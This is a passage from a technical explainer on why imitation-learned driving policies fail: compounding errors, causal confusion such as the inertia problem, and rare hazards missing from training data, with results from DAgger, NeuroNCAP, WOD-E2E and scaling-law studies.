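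This remains true even if the learner can question the expert while it drives, as in DAgger. In the worlds that Rajaraman and colleagues constructed, any action other than the expert's traps the learner in a dead end for the rest of the drive. Questions asked there are useless, because the expert's advice on dead ends doesn't help anywhere else. DAgger's guarantee still holds, but one wrong action ruins the rest of the drive, so $u$ is about as large as $T$, and $uT\varepsilon$ becomes $T^2\varepsilon$ again. DAgger helps with mistakes from which the expert could recover, such as a drift of 10 cm, but not with irreversible ones, such as driving off a cliff.

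The learner can do better if it knows exactly how each action changes the situation. For this case, Rajaraman and colleagues designed a method that copies the expert wherever a demonstration exists. Elsewhere, it chooses actions so that the situations it reaches match those in a second batch of demonstrations. This reduces the growth from $T^2$ to at most $T^{3/2}$.

Letting the policy act during training can also help. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) studies adversarial imitation, in which the policy learns to fool a second network that is learning to tell its behaviour from the expert's. The policy's loss then depends on the situations it reaches itself. The paper proves that the gap between the policy's performance and the expert's grows in proportion to the effective length of the task, whereas for behaviour cloning it can grow with the square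 of that length. But the two results start from different measures of training error, so they don't show that adversarial imitation is always better.

In 2024, Dylan Foster and colleagues found conditions under which plain behaviour cloning performs no worse on longer tasks. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) discusses this as the most favourable result for imitation. The result uses the log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy assigned to the expert's action. A policy that gave the expert's action a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6.

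Foster's conditions remove both factors of $T$. In the setting of Rajaraman and colleagues, the expert may follow a different rule at every step, so what a learner sees at step 5 is no help at step 500. If one rule applies throughout, each demonstration supplies about $T$ times as many useful examples, and the error rate falls accordingly. The other factor disappears if the total penalty for a drive has a fixed ceiling, for instance if it is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Both conditions are plausible for driving. But the result also requires that the policy can match the expert's actions exactly, or at least match their probabilities closely, which is a problem for steering.

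### Continuous actions and two systems that look the same

A policy that outputs a steering value almost never matches the expert exactly, whereas one that chooses among left, straight and right can. If the expert steers 0.1000 and the policy outputs 0.1001, that counts as a disagreement, so $\varepsilon$ is practically 1 and the bound $T^2\varepsilon$ is useless. Simchowitz and colleagues demonstrate this with a simple learning problem in which the chance of an exact match stays zero even though the average error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ after $n$ examples. Rounding the steering to a limited set of values makes exact matches possible again, but it introduces rounding errors, which can also compound.

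The natural hope is that tiny steering errors have tiny effects. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that this can fail even in systems that are stable in a very strong sense, where the effect of any disturbance shrinks exponentially over time, both when the system is left alone and when the expert controls it. Let $\varepsilon_n$ be the error on the expert's situations that a good learner achieves with $n$ demonstrations. For any method that learns only from demonstrations and produces a smooth, deterministic policy, there is a stable system in which

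$$\text{error when driving}\ \ge\ C\,\min\left\{1.05^{T}\varepsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}$$

$C$ is a constant, $L$ limits how steep the policy can be, and $M$ limits how sharply it can curve. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The growth stops only at the ceiling on the right, which more data does not lower.

The proof relies on two systems that a learner can't tell apart from the demonstrations. With one of the parameter values that Simchowitz and colleagues allow, each has two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and the policy adds an action $(u,v)$ at every step:

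$$\text{System A:}\quad x'=1.4x+0.6y+u,\qquad y'=-0.6x+0.2y+v$$
$$\text{System B:}\quad x'=-0.9x+0.6y+u,\qquad y'=0.2y+v$$

Without any action, both systems settle to zero. In A, $x$ would grow by 40% a step on its own, but $y$ reacts to it and pulls it back.

In the demonstrations that matter, $x$ is always zero. The experts for both systems then choose $u=-0.6y$ and $v=0$, which cancels the effect of $y$ on $x$ and keeps $x$ at zero. In both systems $y$ shrinks to a fifth of its size at every step, so the recordings from A and B are identical, and they don't show what to do when $x$ is not zero.

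A smooth policy is approximately linear close to zero, so a policy that has copied the experts' response to $y$ must have the form $u=ax-0.6y$ there, for some number $a$. In system A, the next $x$ is then $(1.4+a)x$, which shrinks only if $a$ is between −2.4 and −0.4. In system B, it is $(a-0.9)x$, which shrinks only if $a$ is between −0.1 and 1.9. No value of $a$ makes $x$ shrink in both systems. The best compromise, −0.25, makes $x$ grow by 15% per step in either system, so an error of one centimetre would become a metre after 33 steps.

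Copying the expert causes the trouble here. The copied term $-0.6y$ removes the reaction that steadied system A, and the policy has not learned how to replace it. A policy that did nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate the expert poorly. The construction then only needs something to push $x$ slightly away from zero, so Simchowitz and colleagues start some of the demonstrations in a separate region, where the expert's action is hard to learn exactly.

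When policies were trained on a system of this kind, their error on held-out demonstrations fell while their error in closed loop rose. An engineer who chose by validation loss alone would have picked one of the worst versions. Random actions did better over time than any of the learned policies, because the system settles on its own.

The theorem does not cover policies with memory, which could use the response of $x$ to one action to identify the system and choose the right correction from then on. But Simchowitz and colleagues proved that if the system is unstable when left alone, then in the worst case the error grows exponentially under any policy learned only from the expert's demonstrations.

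Better demonstrations can limit this growth. With plain behaviour cloning, the error when driving grows only in proportion to $T$ if the expert's situations are sufficiently spread out in every direction, the expert and the policy are both smooth, the expert keeps the system stable, and the training error is already small. In the example, recordings with $x$ slightly above and below zero would show which correction works. The demonstrations have to include small deviations and the expert's response to them, which Pomerleau's and NVIDIA's shifted images supplied artificially.

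### Committing to several actions, or disturbing the expert

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analysed two remedies that robotics researchers were already using. Neither requires an expert to label the policy's own mistakes.

In action chunking, the policy outputs several actions at once and carries them all out before taking a new observation. In a system that is stable when left alone, errors fade during each chunk because the policy can't keep reacting wrongly to them. Zhang and colleagues proved that with long enough chunks, the error when driving is at most a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the task. The proof assumes that the policy would be stable in some hypothetical version of the system, which need not resemble the real one.

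Chunking protects against growing errors only if the policy carries out the chunk, so predicting eight actions and using only the first doesn't help. In a simulated task where a robot arm hangs up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate, while the number of actions predicted mattered much less. Chunking was disastrous for a simulated running robot, which is unstable without constant corrections.

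Noise injection, which Codevilla and colleagues had used in a similar form, works in such unstable systems too. A program adds small random disturbances to the expert's commands, but the recordings keep the command that the expert intended. If half the demonstrations contain noise of size $\sigma$ and half are clean, Zhang and colleagues show that

$$\text{squared error when driving}\ \lesssim\ \frac{T}{\sigma^2}\times\text{squared error on the demonstrations}$$

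up to constants that depend on the system. The growth is again proportional to $T$, as long as the expert and the system respond smoothly and the noise isn't too large. Within that limit, larger disturbances are better.

Random noise is enough because a policy's mistakes also reach the car through its commands. Steering noise therefore pushes the car in the same directions as steering errors would, and furthest where such errors grow fastest. Noise-free demonstrations also matter, because with noise in every run, the recordings drift away from the expert's normal path and the policy never learns that path precisely.

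In the experiments, noise injection collected all its data in one go, yet performed about as well as DAgger on the running robot. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger sometimes did worse because its early policies performed so badly that the situations they reached were of little use to learn from. Training on the disturbed commands instead of the intended ones failed badly when the noise was large.

Codevilla and colleagues had disturbed only about a tenth of their recording, far less than half, but Zhang and colleagues also found that the exact proportion mattered little once there were enough disturbed runs.

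### How far the theorems apply to a car

The bounds describe the worst case, and lane keeping is much more forgiving. NVIDIA's car averaged 500 km between interventions on simple stretches of motorway, which is 180,000 decisions at 100 km/h and ten decisions a second. For the bound $T^2\varepsilon$ to guarantee a total extra cost below 1 over that distance, the network would have to make fewer than one mistake in 32 billion decisions. It certainly didn't match human steering that closely, but it had learned from examples of recovery, so most of its errors disappeared within seconds.

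The example of the two systems also depends on the learner not knowing how the system responds, which is less of a problem for the car itself than for the traffic around it. Engineers know quite accurately how a car responds to its steering wheel, and NVIDIA's replay simulator contained a mathematical model of that response. No comparable model exists for how a cyclist or another driver will respond to the car, and recordings of a careful driver contain few examples of how other road users react to a careless one.

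Action chunking doesn't transfer directly to steering commands. A car that points slightly away from the lane's direction keeps moving sideways until the steering corrects it, so the system is unstable when left alone. Zhang and colleagues note that robot arms avoid this problem when the policy outputs target positions and a fast controller moves the arm to them. A driving policy has a similar advantage if it outputs a trajectory for a separate controller to follow. The controller can correct small deviations from the trajectory, but not errors in the trajectory itself. Long chunks would also delay the response to a pedestrian. At 15 metres per second, a car that commits to two seconds of driving covers 30 metres before it can change its plan.

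Most of these theorems also assume that the policy observes everything relevant about its situation, but a camera can't see behind a parked van. Bounds that add up a penalty for each decision fit a car that drives badly for a while better than one that hits somebody. Noise injection only produces demonstrations close to the expert's normal path. Disturbing the steering will show a policy how to return from the edge of a lane, but it won't provide examples of a child running into the road.

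## Learning the wrong cue from human driving

A policy can also fail in situations that its training data cover well if it relies on a cue that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it. This failure is called causal confusion. ALVINN relied on smeared road markings and NVIDIA's network on distorted lamp posts, both by-products of image editing. Ordinary recordings of good driving also contain misleading cues, and the most troublesome is the car's own speed.

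### A car that never moves off

Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 30 seconds while a computer records ten frames a second. The car is stationary in all 300 frames, and the driver presses the accelerator only in the last one. The rule "if the speed is zero, stay stopped" predicts the driver's action correctly in 299 frames, or 99.7%. A policy based on the traffic light that misreads it in 1% of frames is correct in only 297.

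An engineer comparing the two policies on recordings would choose the first, but on the road it would never pull away from a stop. It responds to a speed of zero by staying stopped, which keeps the speed at zero. The second policy would move slightly once or twice at the red light, then drive away when it turned green.

The usual training objectives don't prevent this. If the driver pressed the accelerator to 0.6 in that one frame, a policy that looks only at speed minimises its squared error by outputting the average, 0.002, which is too little to move the car. With absolute error, the best output is the median, which is 0. Recording a thousand more waits of the same kind would not change either number.

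The policy has learned a wrong rule, that a stationary car should stay still. Drift doesn't explain the error, because nearly every recorded wait ends with a stationary car at a green light, so the situation is familiar. Recordings held back for validation don't expose the error because the human driver always moved off in the end. The link between standing still and staying still fails only when the policy chooses the actions.

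Robot arms can fail in the same way. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) describes arms that never started their task because the demonstrations began with idle frames. Removing those frames raised the success rate from 5% to 49%, while the validation results got slightly worse. Idle frames are harder to trim from driving data, since a car has to learn to wait at red lights.

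### More information, worse driving

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. One policy learns from images that include the dashboard, and another from the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the recorded braking well, but the first has learned to brake when the light is on, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. The second has to base its braking on the view of the road.

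Behaviour cloning learns $p(a\mid x)$, the probability of an action given what the car observes. A reliable policy needs $p(a\mid do(x))$, the probability of the expert's action if somebody set $x$ by hand. When the brake light is on, the probability that the driver is braking is close to 1, but if a mechanic switched the light on, the driver would brake no more often than usual.

De Haan and colleagues tested this on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to what the policy observed. In the games, the action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Policies that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match policies that didn't, or never matched them. In Pong, seeing the previous action lowered the policy's error on held-out demonstrations but also lowered its score in play.

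Dequan Wang and colleagues ran a driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that did not, but it drove only about half as far and had roughly twice as many interventions and collisions.

Statistics on the recordings alone may not identify the misleading cue. In MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to climb a hill, the expert's action depends on two quantities. De Haan and colleagues found that these carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the action. The previous action had no influence on the expert, yet it carried 0.654 bits, more than the first of the two real causes.

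### The inertia problem

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found that a car in the CARLA simulator could fail to move off, which they called the inertia problem. Their policy received one camera image, a navigation command and the car's speed. They trained it on 10 of the 100 hours in their dataset to imitate a driving program that had full knowledge of the simulated town.

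The policy drove 25 test trips at each of three levels of traffic. A trip failed if the car had a significant collision or ran out of time. In the training town, the policy completed 97% of trips on empty streets, 83% in regular traffic and 42% in dense traffic. In a new town with new weather, the rates were 90%, 56% and 24%. The unfamiliar surroundings therefore made little difference on empty streets, and other road users caused most of the failures.

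More data sometimes made the policy worse. On empty streets in the new town and weather, training on all 100 hours reduced the success rate from 91% to 55% and raised the share of trips that ran out of time from 4% to 42%. In the new town with familiar weather, success instead rose from 66% to 72%. But when Codevilla and colleagues repeated the training four times with each amount of data, 10 hours gave the best results in most conditions, and the inertia problem became more common with more data.

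They attribute this to bias in the recordings. Most driving consists of a few simple behaviours, so extra hours add many near-repetitions and few new reactions. The policy also reacted better to car models and colours common in the training data. Increasing the training data from 10 to 100 hours reduced the share of traffic lights it crossed on red from 47% to 27% in the training town, but raised it from 64% to 78% in the new town and weather.

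Chance also affected the results. Codevilla and colleagues trained the same network on the same data 12 times, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. By their estimate, the success rate in dense traffic could vary by as much as 42%. Starting from a network already trained to recognise objects in photographs reduced the variation to 4% on empty streets, but only to 38% in dense traffic. Of two otherwise identical policies, one often hit other vehicles and the other often stopped for no reason. Several rules evidently fit the recordings about equally well, and chance partly determines which one the network learns.

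### Speed as a shortcut in a 2026 model

Much larger networks can still depend too heavily on the car's own motion. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (*Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, 2026) studied Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that also writes out its reasoning in words. They tested it on 120 recorded clips of unusual events, removing one input at a time. Removing the record of the car's recent motion changed the planned movement along the road about 12 times as much as blanking the cameras did.

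That ratio doesn't by itself prove a fault, since a car's current speed largely determines where it will be in the next few seconds. Stronger evidence comes from simulated scenes with a stationary obstacle in the lane. A simple decoder could detect the obstacle almost perfectly from the model's internal representation of the images, yet 58% of the planned trajectories ran into it. When a stopped vehicle was turned sideways across the lane, the share of written explanations that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

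The failure persisted in closed loop. In 24 scenes where the car ahead stopped and only braking could prevent a collision, the model slowed by about 2 metres per second but still hit the car in 13. Cercola and colleagues prevented all 13 collisions without retraining by pushing the planned trajectory away from the obstacle while the model generated it. The model could therefore plan a safe stop, but its visual input had too little influence on its speed. That version of the fix used the obstacle's exact position, which a real car has to estimate.

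### Taking the cue away

The simplest remedy is to withhold the misleading input. LeCun and colleagues gave DAVE images from only one moment, and ChauffeurNet was trained with the car's past motion hidden in some examples. Hiding inputs at random is easy but unreliable. In de Haan and colleagues' tests, it helped on both control tasks but on only one of the three Atari games. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the common case in which a policy repeats the expert's previous action, using a method that needs only recordings.

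Withholding an input also discards useful information. Without the car's current speed, a policy can't determine whether to accelerate or brake to reach its target speed. Another input may provide the same shortcut. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a study of drone flight, a policy that could no longer copy its last speed command relied on the measured velocity instead.

Codevilla and colleagues kept the speed input but also trained the network to estimate the speed from the image. This encouraged it to use visual signs of how fast the car should go, such as free space ahead or a traffic light. On empty streets in the new town and weather, success rose from 66% to 90%, though some cars still got stuck.

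Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, split the planner into two branches. One builds its view of the scene without information about the car's own motion, the other uses that information, and a final module combines their proposals. This makes the system more complicated. Without the motion information, the first branch can blur moving objects in its map of the scene, so they added a training task in which that branch learns from the other's sharper map.

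Correcting a policy's inertia may make it crash more often. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) notes that a car that uses more throttle to avoid getting stuck is more likely to hit other cars. Stalling can hide this risk, as results in *Lao Siji* show. The standard openpilot model had the best collision score of seven systems in one simulator, partly because it often stalled and completed only 22% of its routes on average. After further training, it completed 54%, but its collision score fell from 0.82 to 0.77. The paper does not establish whether causal confusion made the original model stall.

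### Finding the real causes by experiment

De Haan and colleagues tried to find out which inputs matter instead of guessing which to remove. They describe a situation by $n$ separate factors and use a mask $G$, a list of $n$ ones and zeros, to show or hide each factor. A single network learns to act under every mask:

$$\pi_G(x)=f_\phi([x\odot G,\,G])$$

Here $x\odot G$ is the observation with the hidden factors set to zero, and $f_\phi$ is the network. With 30 factors there are about a billion masks, too many to test one by one, so the search works as follows:

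1. The network learns from the demonstrations, with a random mask for each example.
2. The policy performs the task with one mask, and the computer records its total reward.
3. A linear regression estimates how much each factor helps or harms the reward.
4. The next trial uses a mask that favours the helpful factors. After a set number of trials, the most promising mask is kept.

In a second version, the computer selects the situations in which the masks lead to the most different actions. An expert says what to do in each one, and the computer looks for the mask that best predicts the expert's answers.

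On MountainCar and a simulated hopping robot, the trial version recovered most of the lost performance within tens of attempts. Adversarial imitation needed about 1,500 attempts on the hopping robot. The question version beat DAgger with far fewer questions. To reach similar rewards, DAgger needed hundreds of questions on MountainCar and tens of thousands on the robot. But in the Atari games, only the trial version worked.

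Both versions need observations that are already split into separate factors, and camera images are not. For the games, a second network had to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers, and this alone reduced performance somewhat. De Haan and colleagues did not test their remedy on driving. The trial version should be run in a simulator, because some trials would hide pedestrians from the policy, which would be dangerous on a real road.

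In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the state in which each run starts, since no earlier action can have produced a misleading link at that point. This lets them avoid both questioning an expert and using rewards. Their method, too, needs observations split into separate factors, and they tested it only on two simple control tasks.

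DAgger can also break a false link without identifying it. If a policy gets stuck at a green light for 30 seconds, the expert labels 300 stationary frames with "accelerate", and the rule "stay stopped" no longer predicts the labels well. Training in closed loop may also make the car's own motion a helpful input again. In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) report that this input improved their planner, which learned by driving in a simulator. A planner trained only on recordings lost nearly 10 points out of 100 when it received similar information.

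### When the expert sees more than the learner

A wrong cue can also come from the expert. Many policies in CARLA learn from a privileged teacher, a driving program with access to the exact state of the simulated world. If a parked van hides a pedestrian, the teacher brakes for her. The learner receives a picture of a van with the label "brake", and may learn to brake for parked vans.

In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) call such mismatches learner–expert asymmetry. They changed an existing teacher so that it ignored road users and traffic lights outside the learner's camera view. The original teacher also drove with small safety margins because it knew every vehicle's exact speed. The new one braked for visible hazards nearby, slowed down at night and in heavy rain, and left more room for oncoming traffic when it turned.

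They then trained the same network on the same amount of data from each teacher. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. The network's score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100 on routes of about 2 km, and from 83.6 to 84.9 on routes of about 150 metres. The teacher's own scores hardly changed, although it now completed 93% of the distance on the long routes instead of all of it.

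The learner also had less information about the route. The teacher followed a detailed path, while the learner received only the next target point, often some distance ahead. Because the teacher's path always led towards that point, the learner sometimes steered straight at it, even with an obstacle in the way. Nguyen and colleagues fed the target into the network earlier, together with information about the scene, and added the previous and following points. The score on the long routes rose to 42.1, but the car left its route more often, because steering at the target had also helped it return after a mistake.

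Matching the teacher's and learner's views takes a lot of hand-tuning, and Nguyen and colleagues tested it only with a rule-based teacher in simulation. Engineers can't make a human driver ignore a cyclist in the mirror, so with human recordings they would have to give the learner more sensors or remove the moments when the driver reacted to something the cameras missed.

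## Rare and dangerous situations that recordings lack

Recordings of good driving would contain few examples of recovery and few hazards, even with perfect sensors. Recovery is rare because a good driver almost never strays halfway across a lane line. Hazards such as a child running into the road or a vehicle burning at the roadside are rare regardless of how well anyone drives.

A remedy for one gap may not help with the other. Shifted images and steering noise add no hazards to the street around the car. A thousand recordings of children running into the road would not show how to get back from the lane line if careful drivers had made them all from the middle of the lane. DAgger records whatever the policy encounters, so it collects hazards only if they happen to occur on the road or in the simulator. An emergency can require both skills, since a car that swerves around a child may cross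 the line and have to return.

### How little danger the recordings contain

Safety-critical interactions make up less than 0.03% of real driving time, according to *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, NVIDIA's 72 hours of recordings from 2016 would contain at most 78 seconds of them, or about 780 frames at 10 frames per second. Waymo trained ChauffeurNet on about 60 days of driving, which would contain at most 26 minutes of these interactions.

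The figure comes from *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which describes a Waymo dataset of difficult driving situations. To find out how rare such situations are, the team searched 6,391,012 miles of recent driving logs. Automatic rules and a multimodal language model picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or roughly 2,070 miles (0.032% of the total).

The original figure is therefore a share of distance, not time. It covers the long tail of situations that are each rare but together matter for safety, not just dangerous interactions. Waymo's 11 categories include cyclists losing control, animals on the road and roadside fires, but also diversions around roadworks, motorway merges and cable cars at junctions.

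These two differences have opposite effects. Cars probably cover difficult miles more slowly than average, so those miles would take up more than 0.03% of driving time. But many long-tail situations are not dangerous, so the share of real emergencies is smaller. The automatic search may also have missed hazards that its rules did not cover. The 78 seconds are therefore a rough guide to the scale of the problem, not a maximum. They would come to about seven seconds per category if split evenly among the 11 categories.

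Public datasets have a similar imbalance. In *Large Language Model Enhanced Differentiable Trajectory Planning for IoT-Enabled Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) sorted about 20 million scenarios from the planning dataset nuPlan and found that most were simple, with only a small proportion of complex and rare ones.

### Why rare moments have little effect on training

Because behaviour cloning minimises an average, a moment's weight depends on how often its kind occurs and not on what is at stake. Suppose a policy's squared error in acceleration is 0.01 in ordinary frames and 1 in the 0.03% of frames that show an emergency, because it doesn't brake. Its average loss is

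$$0.9997\times 0.01+0.0003\times 1\approx 0.0103$$

If the policy handled emergencies as accurately as ordinary driving, its average error would fall to 0.0100. Making ordinary driving 3% more accurate would reduce the average error by the same amount without improving how the policy handles emergencies.

Engineers can give rare frames more weight in training, much as NVIDIA raised the proportion of curves. Each emergency frame would have to count about 3,300 times for the emergencies to have as much total weight as all other driving. But weighting adds no new examples, so with only a minute or so of emergencies, the network could memorise the particular child and van in those recordings.

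The loss also doesn't measure the consequences of an error. Suppose a driver travelling at 15 metres per second sees a child 20 metres ahead, immediately brakes at 6 metres per second squared and stops about a metre short. A policy that brakes at 8 stops with 6 metres to spare, while one that brakes at 4 hits the child at about 29 km/h. Both differ from the driver's braking by 2, so they have the same squared error.

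The recording can't correct this because the driver avoided the collision, so no frame shows the car braking too late. Nothing in the recording marks this stop as more important than a gentle one at a red light. Recordings of crashes would show the consequences, but a policy that copied them would learn the driving that caused the crashes.

### Waymo's long-tail dataset

WOD-E2E consists of 4,021 driving segments, each 20 seconds long, with images from eight cameras, the car's recent motion and a simple route command. Waymo released 2,037 segments for training and 479 for validation, and kept the remaining 1,505 for testing. For each test segment, a model receives the first 12 seconds and plans the next five in open loop.

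A driver can often avoid a hazard in several ways, so a comparison with the recorded path alone would be unfair. People rated three possible trajectories for each critical moment. Each trajectory started with 10 points and lost two for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. At least one of the three had to reach an acceptable score of 6 or more.

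A planned trajectory receives the full rating $s$ of a reference trajectory if it stays within a set distance of it. At normal speeds, after three seconds, the limits are 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise. Beyond them, the score falls to

$$s\times 0.1^{\,q-1}$$

where $q$ is the larger of the two deviations, each divided by its limit. A plan that is 1.5 metres to the side of a trajectory rated 10 thus scores 3.2. The model receives the best score that any of the three references gives it, averaged over the positions after three and five seconds, with a minimum of 4. Waymo ranks entries to its public challenge by this Rater Feedback Score, averaged over the 11 categories so that the common ones don't dominate.

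Among the entries that Xu, Lin and colleagues describe in detail, a lightweight network scored 7.54 and the best system, Poutine, scored 7.99. Poutine builds on a language model that also processes images. The minimum score of 4 makes these results look better than they are. A model that turned right when all three rated trajectories turned left still received a 4.

The score is still more informative than the distance from a recorded path. The 2026 supplement to *WOD-E2E* reports that the score agreed with a simulation in which traffic reacts on the best trajectory in 82% of cases, compared with 51% for average distance.

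A trajectory with a high score can still be dangerous. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked people whether planned trajectories added threats that the recorded driver had avoided. In 151 scenes from the dataset, 65% of the trajectories from their own version of Poutine did so, as did 51% of those from another planner, RAP. Even among the trajectories with the highest Rater Feedback Scores, 40% added a threat. The researchers deliberately defined threats broadly, with 32 types that included poor-quality driving and possible future risks. Threats in the collision category appeared in 17% of Poutine's trajectories and 9% of RAP's.

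### NeuroNCAP: detecting the danger without reacting

*NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) tested planners by making them act on their plans. The researchers used neural reconstruction to learn 3D models from recorded drives, which can render camera images from positions the car never occupied. They then moved one of the recorded vehicles into the car's path. In the scenarios, modelled on European crash-avoidance tests, this vehicle is stationary in the lane, has drifted into it while oncoming, or is crossing from the side. If the car keeps its speed and steering, it crashes after about four seconds.

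Ljungbergh and colleagues built the scenarios from 14 sequences in nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and ran each one 100 times with small random changes. They tested two jointly trained research systems, UniAD and VAD, with and without a conventional program that pushed the planned trajectory away from predicted obstacles. For comparison, they tested a simple rule that braked whenever an object detected by UniAD was less than two seconds ahead. The table shows how often each system crashed.

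| System | Stationary | Oncoming | Crossing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, network alone | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% | 88.6% |
| VAD, network alone | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% | 92.5% |
| UniAD with correction | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% | 68.7% |
| VAD with correction | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| Simple braking rule | 9.6% | 100% | 100% | 69.9% |

The results for stationary vehicles are the strongest evidence against UniAD's planner, because a simple rule using UniAD's own perception avoided nine out of ten of these crashes. At distances of 5 to 25 metres, UniAD detected the dangerous vehicle at least 83% of the time in every type of scenario. Its planner mostly failed to act on these detections, much like the Alpamayo model that planned to drive into obstacles it had represented correctly.

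Newer planners do better but have the same weakness. Seyam and colleagues measured collision rates of 28.0% for SparseDrive and 37.5% for DiffusionDrive. In about 96% of the collisions, the planner had detected the other vehicle. DiffusionDrive handled most stationary vehicles but crashed in half of the crossing scenarios.

NeuroNCAP does not test for a child running into the road, because its reconstruction method can't render moving people realistically. The dangerous vehicle follows a fixed path, so it never brakes or swerves to avoid a collision.

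### Challenger: aggressive drivers in ordinary scenes

Xu, Li and colleagues created a milder test in *Challenger* (2025). They took ordinary nuScenes scenes, made a surrounding vehicle cut in, tailgate or block the lane, and generated new camera video. They discarded any scene in which the recorded driver's path would have led to a collision, so every remaining scene had at least one safe path.

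On the standard test, 0.26% of VAD's plans collided with something, averaged over the next one, two and three seconds. On the 156 Challenger scenes, this rose to 7.05%, about 27 times the original rate. UniAD's rate rose from 0.29% to 3.95%, DiffusionDrive's from 0.10% to 1.67%, and SparseDrive's from 0.11% to 1.03%. When the researchers re-rendered the original scenes without the aggressive driver, VAD's rate was only 0.37%, so the generated images were not the main cause of the increase.

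The 26-fold increase is less dramatic than it sounds, because the standard test contains so little danger that almost any plan passes. About 93% of VAD's plans still avoided a collision. But the test is open-loop, so it can't measure whether a planner would correct a poor plan a moment later or make things worse.

Ordinary training data can mislead a planner about a hazard. In one failure, a car was overtaking on the ego vehicle's right, but UniAD predicted that it would turn right and did not give way. Xu, Li and colleagues suspect that cars in the right-hand lane usually turned right in the training data.

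### Recovery examples and hazards compared

Seyam and colleagues also tested whether examples of recovery help with hazards. They trained SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive further on 50 generated scenes in which the ego vehicle left its normal path and returned to it, with no dangerous vehicle present. NeuroNCAP collision rates fell slightly, from 28.0% to 23.8% for SparseDrive and from 37.5% to 34.7% for DiffusionDrive. With 50 scenes in which another vehicle threatened the ego vehicle in a way chosen to exploit that planner's weaknesses, the rates fell to 12.2% for SparseDrive and 19.2% for DiffusionDrive.

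The hazards added to the training data also have to suit the planner. Scripted scenes with stationary and oncoming vehicles reduced SparseDrive's rate to 17.9%, but DiffusionDrive's only to 34.3%, hardly better than the recovery examples did.

### Whether more data is enough

A natural response is to record more driving until it includes enough of everything. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested what extra data achieves. At NVIDIA, they trained a simple camera-based network on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. It predicted the car's path for the next three seconds, and they measured how far its final position was from the human driver's. For $h$ hours of data, the error followed the curve

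$$\text{error}=0.543+1.358\,h^{-0.396}$$

where 1 is the error after training on 16 hours. Each doubling of the data removes about 24% of the error above the floor of 0.543. At 8,192 hours, the network is already close to that floor. The last doubling reduced the error from 93.6 to 91.2 cm, and Naumann and colleagues estimated that a further 5% improvement would take 273,000 more hours. A larger network needed only about 3,000 hours to match the smaller one's best result, so part of the limit came from the network rather than the data.

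In closed loop, more training data stopped helping much sooner. In two simulated motorway scenarios with little traffic, a car trained on 256 hours of data drove around 1 km before leaving the road, and more data did not increase that distance. Naumann and colleagues partly blame covariate shift and suggest adding examples of recovery. Differences between real and simulated images may also have contributed, although altering the training images to reduce them did not help.

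*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) similarly reports that, with about 30,000 hours of driving, open-loop error followed a power law but closed-loop performance did not.

Waymo's results are more encouraging. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used nearly half a million hours of driving by human safety drivers. Their models received a list of road users, lane lines and traffic lights instead of camera images, and predicted the movements of up to eight road users for 11 seconds. As the computation $C$ used for training grew, the loss followed

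$$L(C)=aC^{b}+L_\infty$$

with a negative exponent $b$ and a remainder $L_\infty$ that further computation would not remove. The best use of ten times as much computation was a model about four times as large with nearly three times as many examples.

Baniodeh and colleagues then adapted the models to follow a route and let them drive in 30-second simulations, where some other road users could react. A run failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or less progress than the human driver had. The number of failures also fell along a power law towards a constant, so larger models trained on more data did drive better.

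Several differences could explain why Waymo saw gains and NVIDIA didn't. Waymo's models didn't have to interpret simulated images, and at every step they generated 128 possible trajectories and chose one close to the others. They also picked movements from a fixed set, which Baniodeh and colleagues suspect may limit compounding errors. But Waymo's failure count combines collisions with driving too slowly, so it doesn't show how much safer the larger models were in emergencies.

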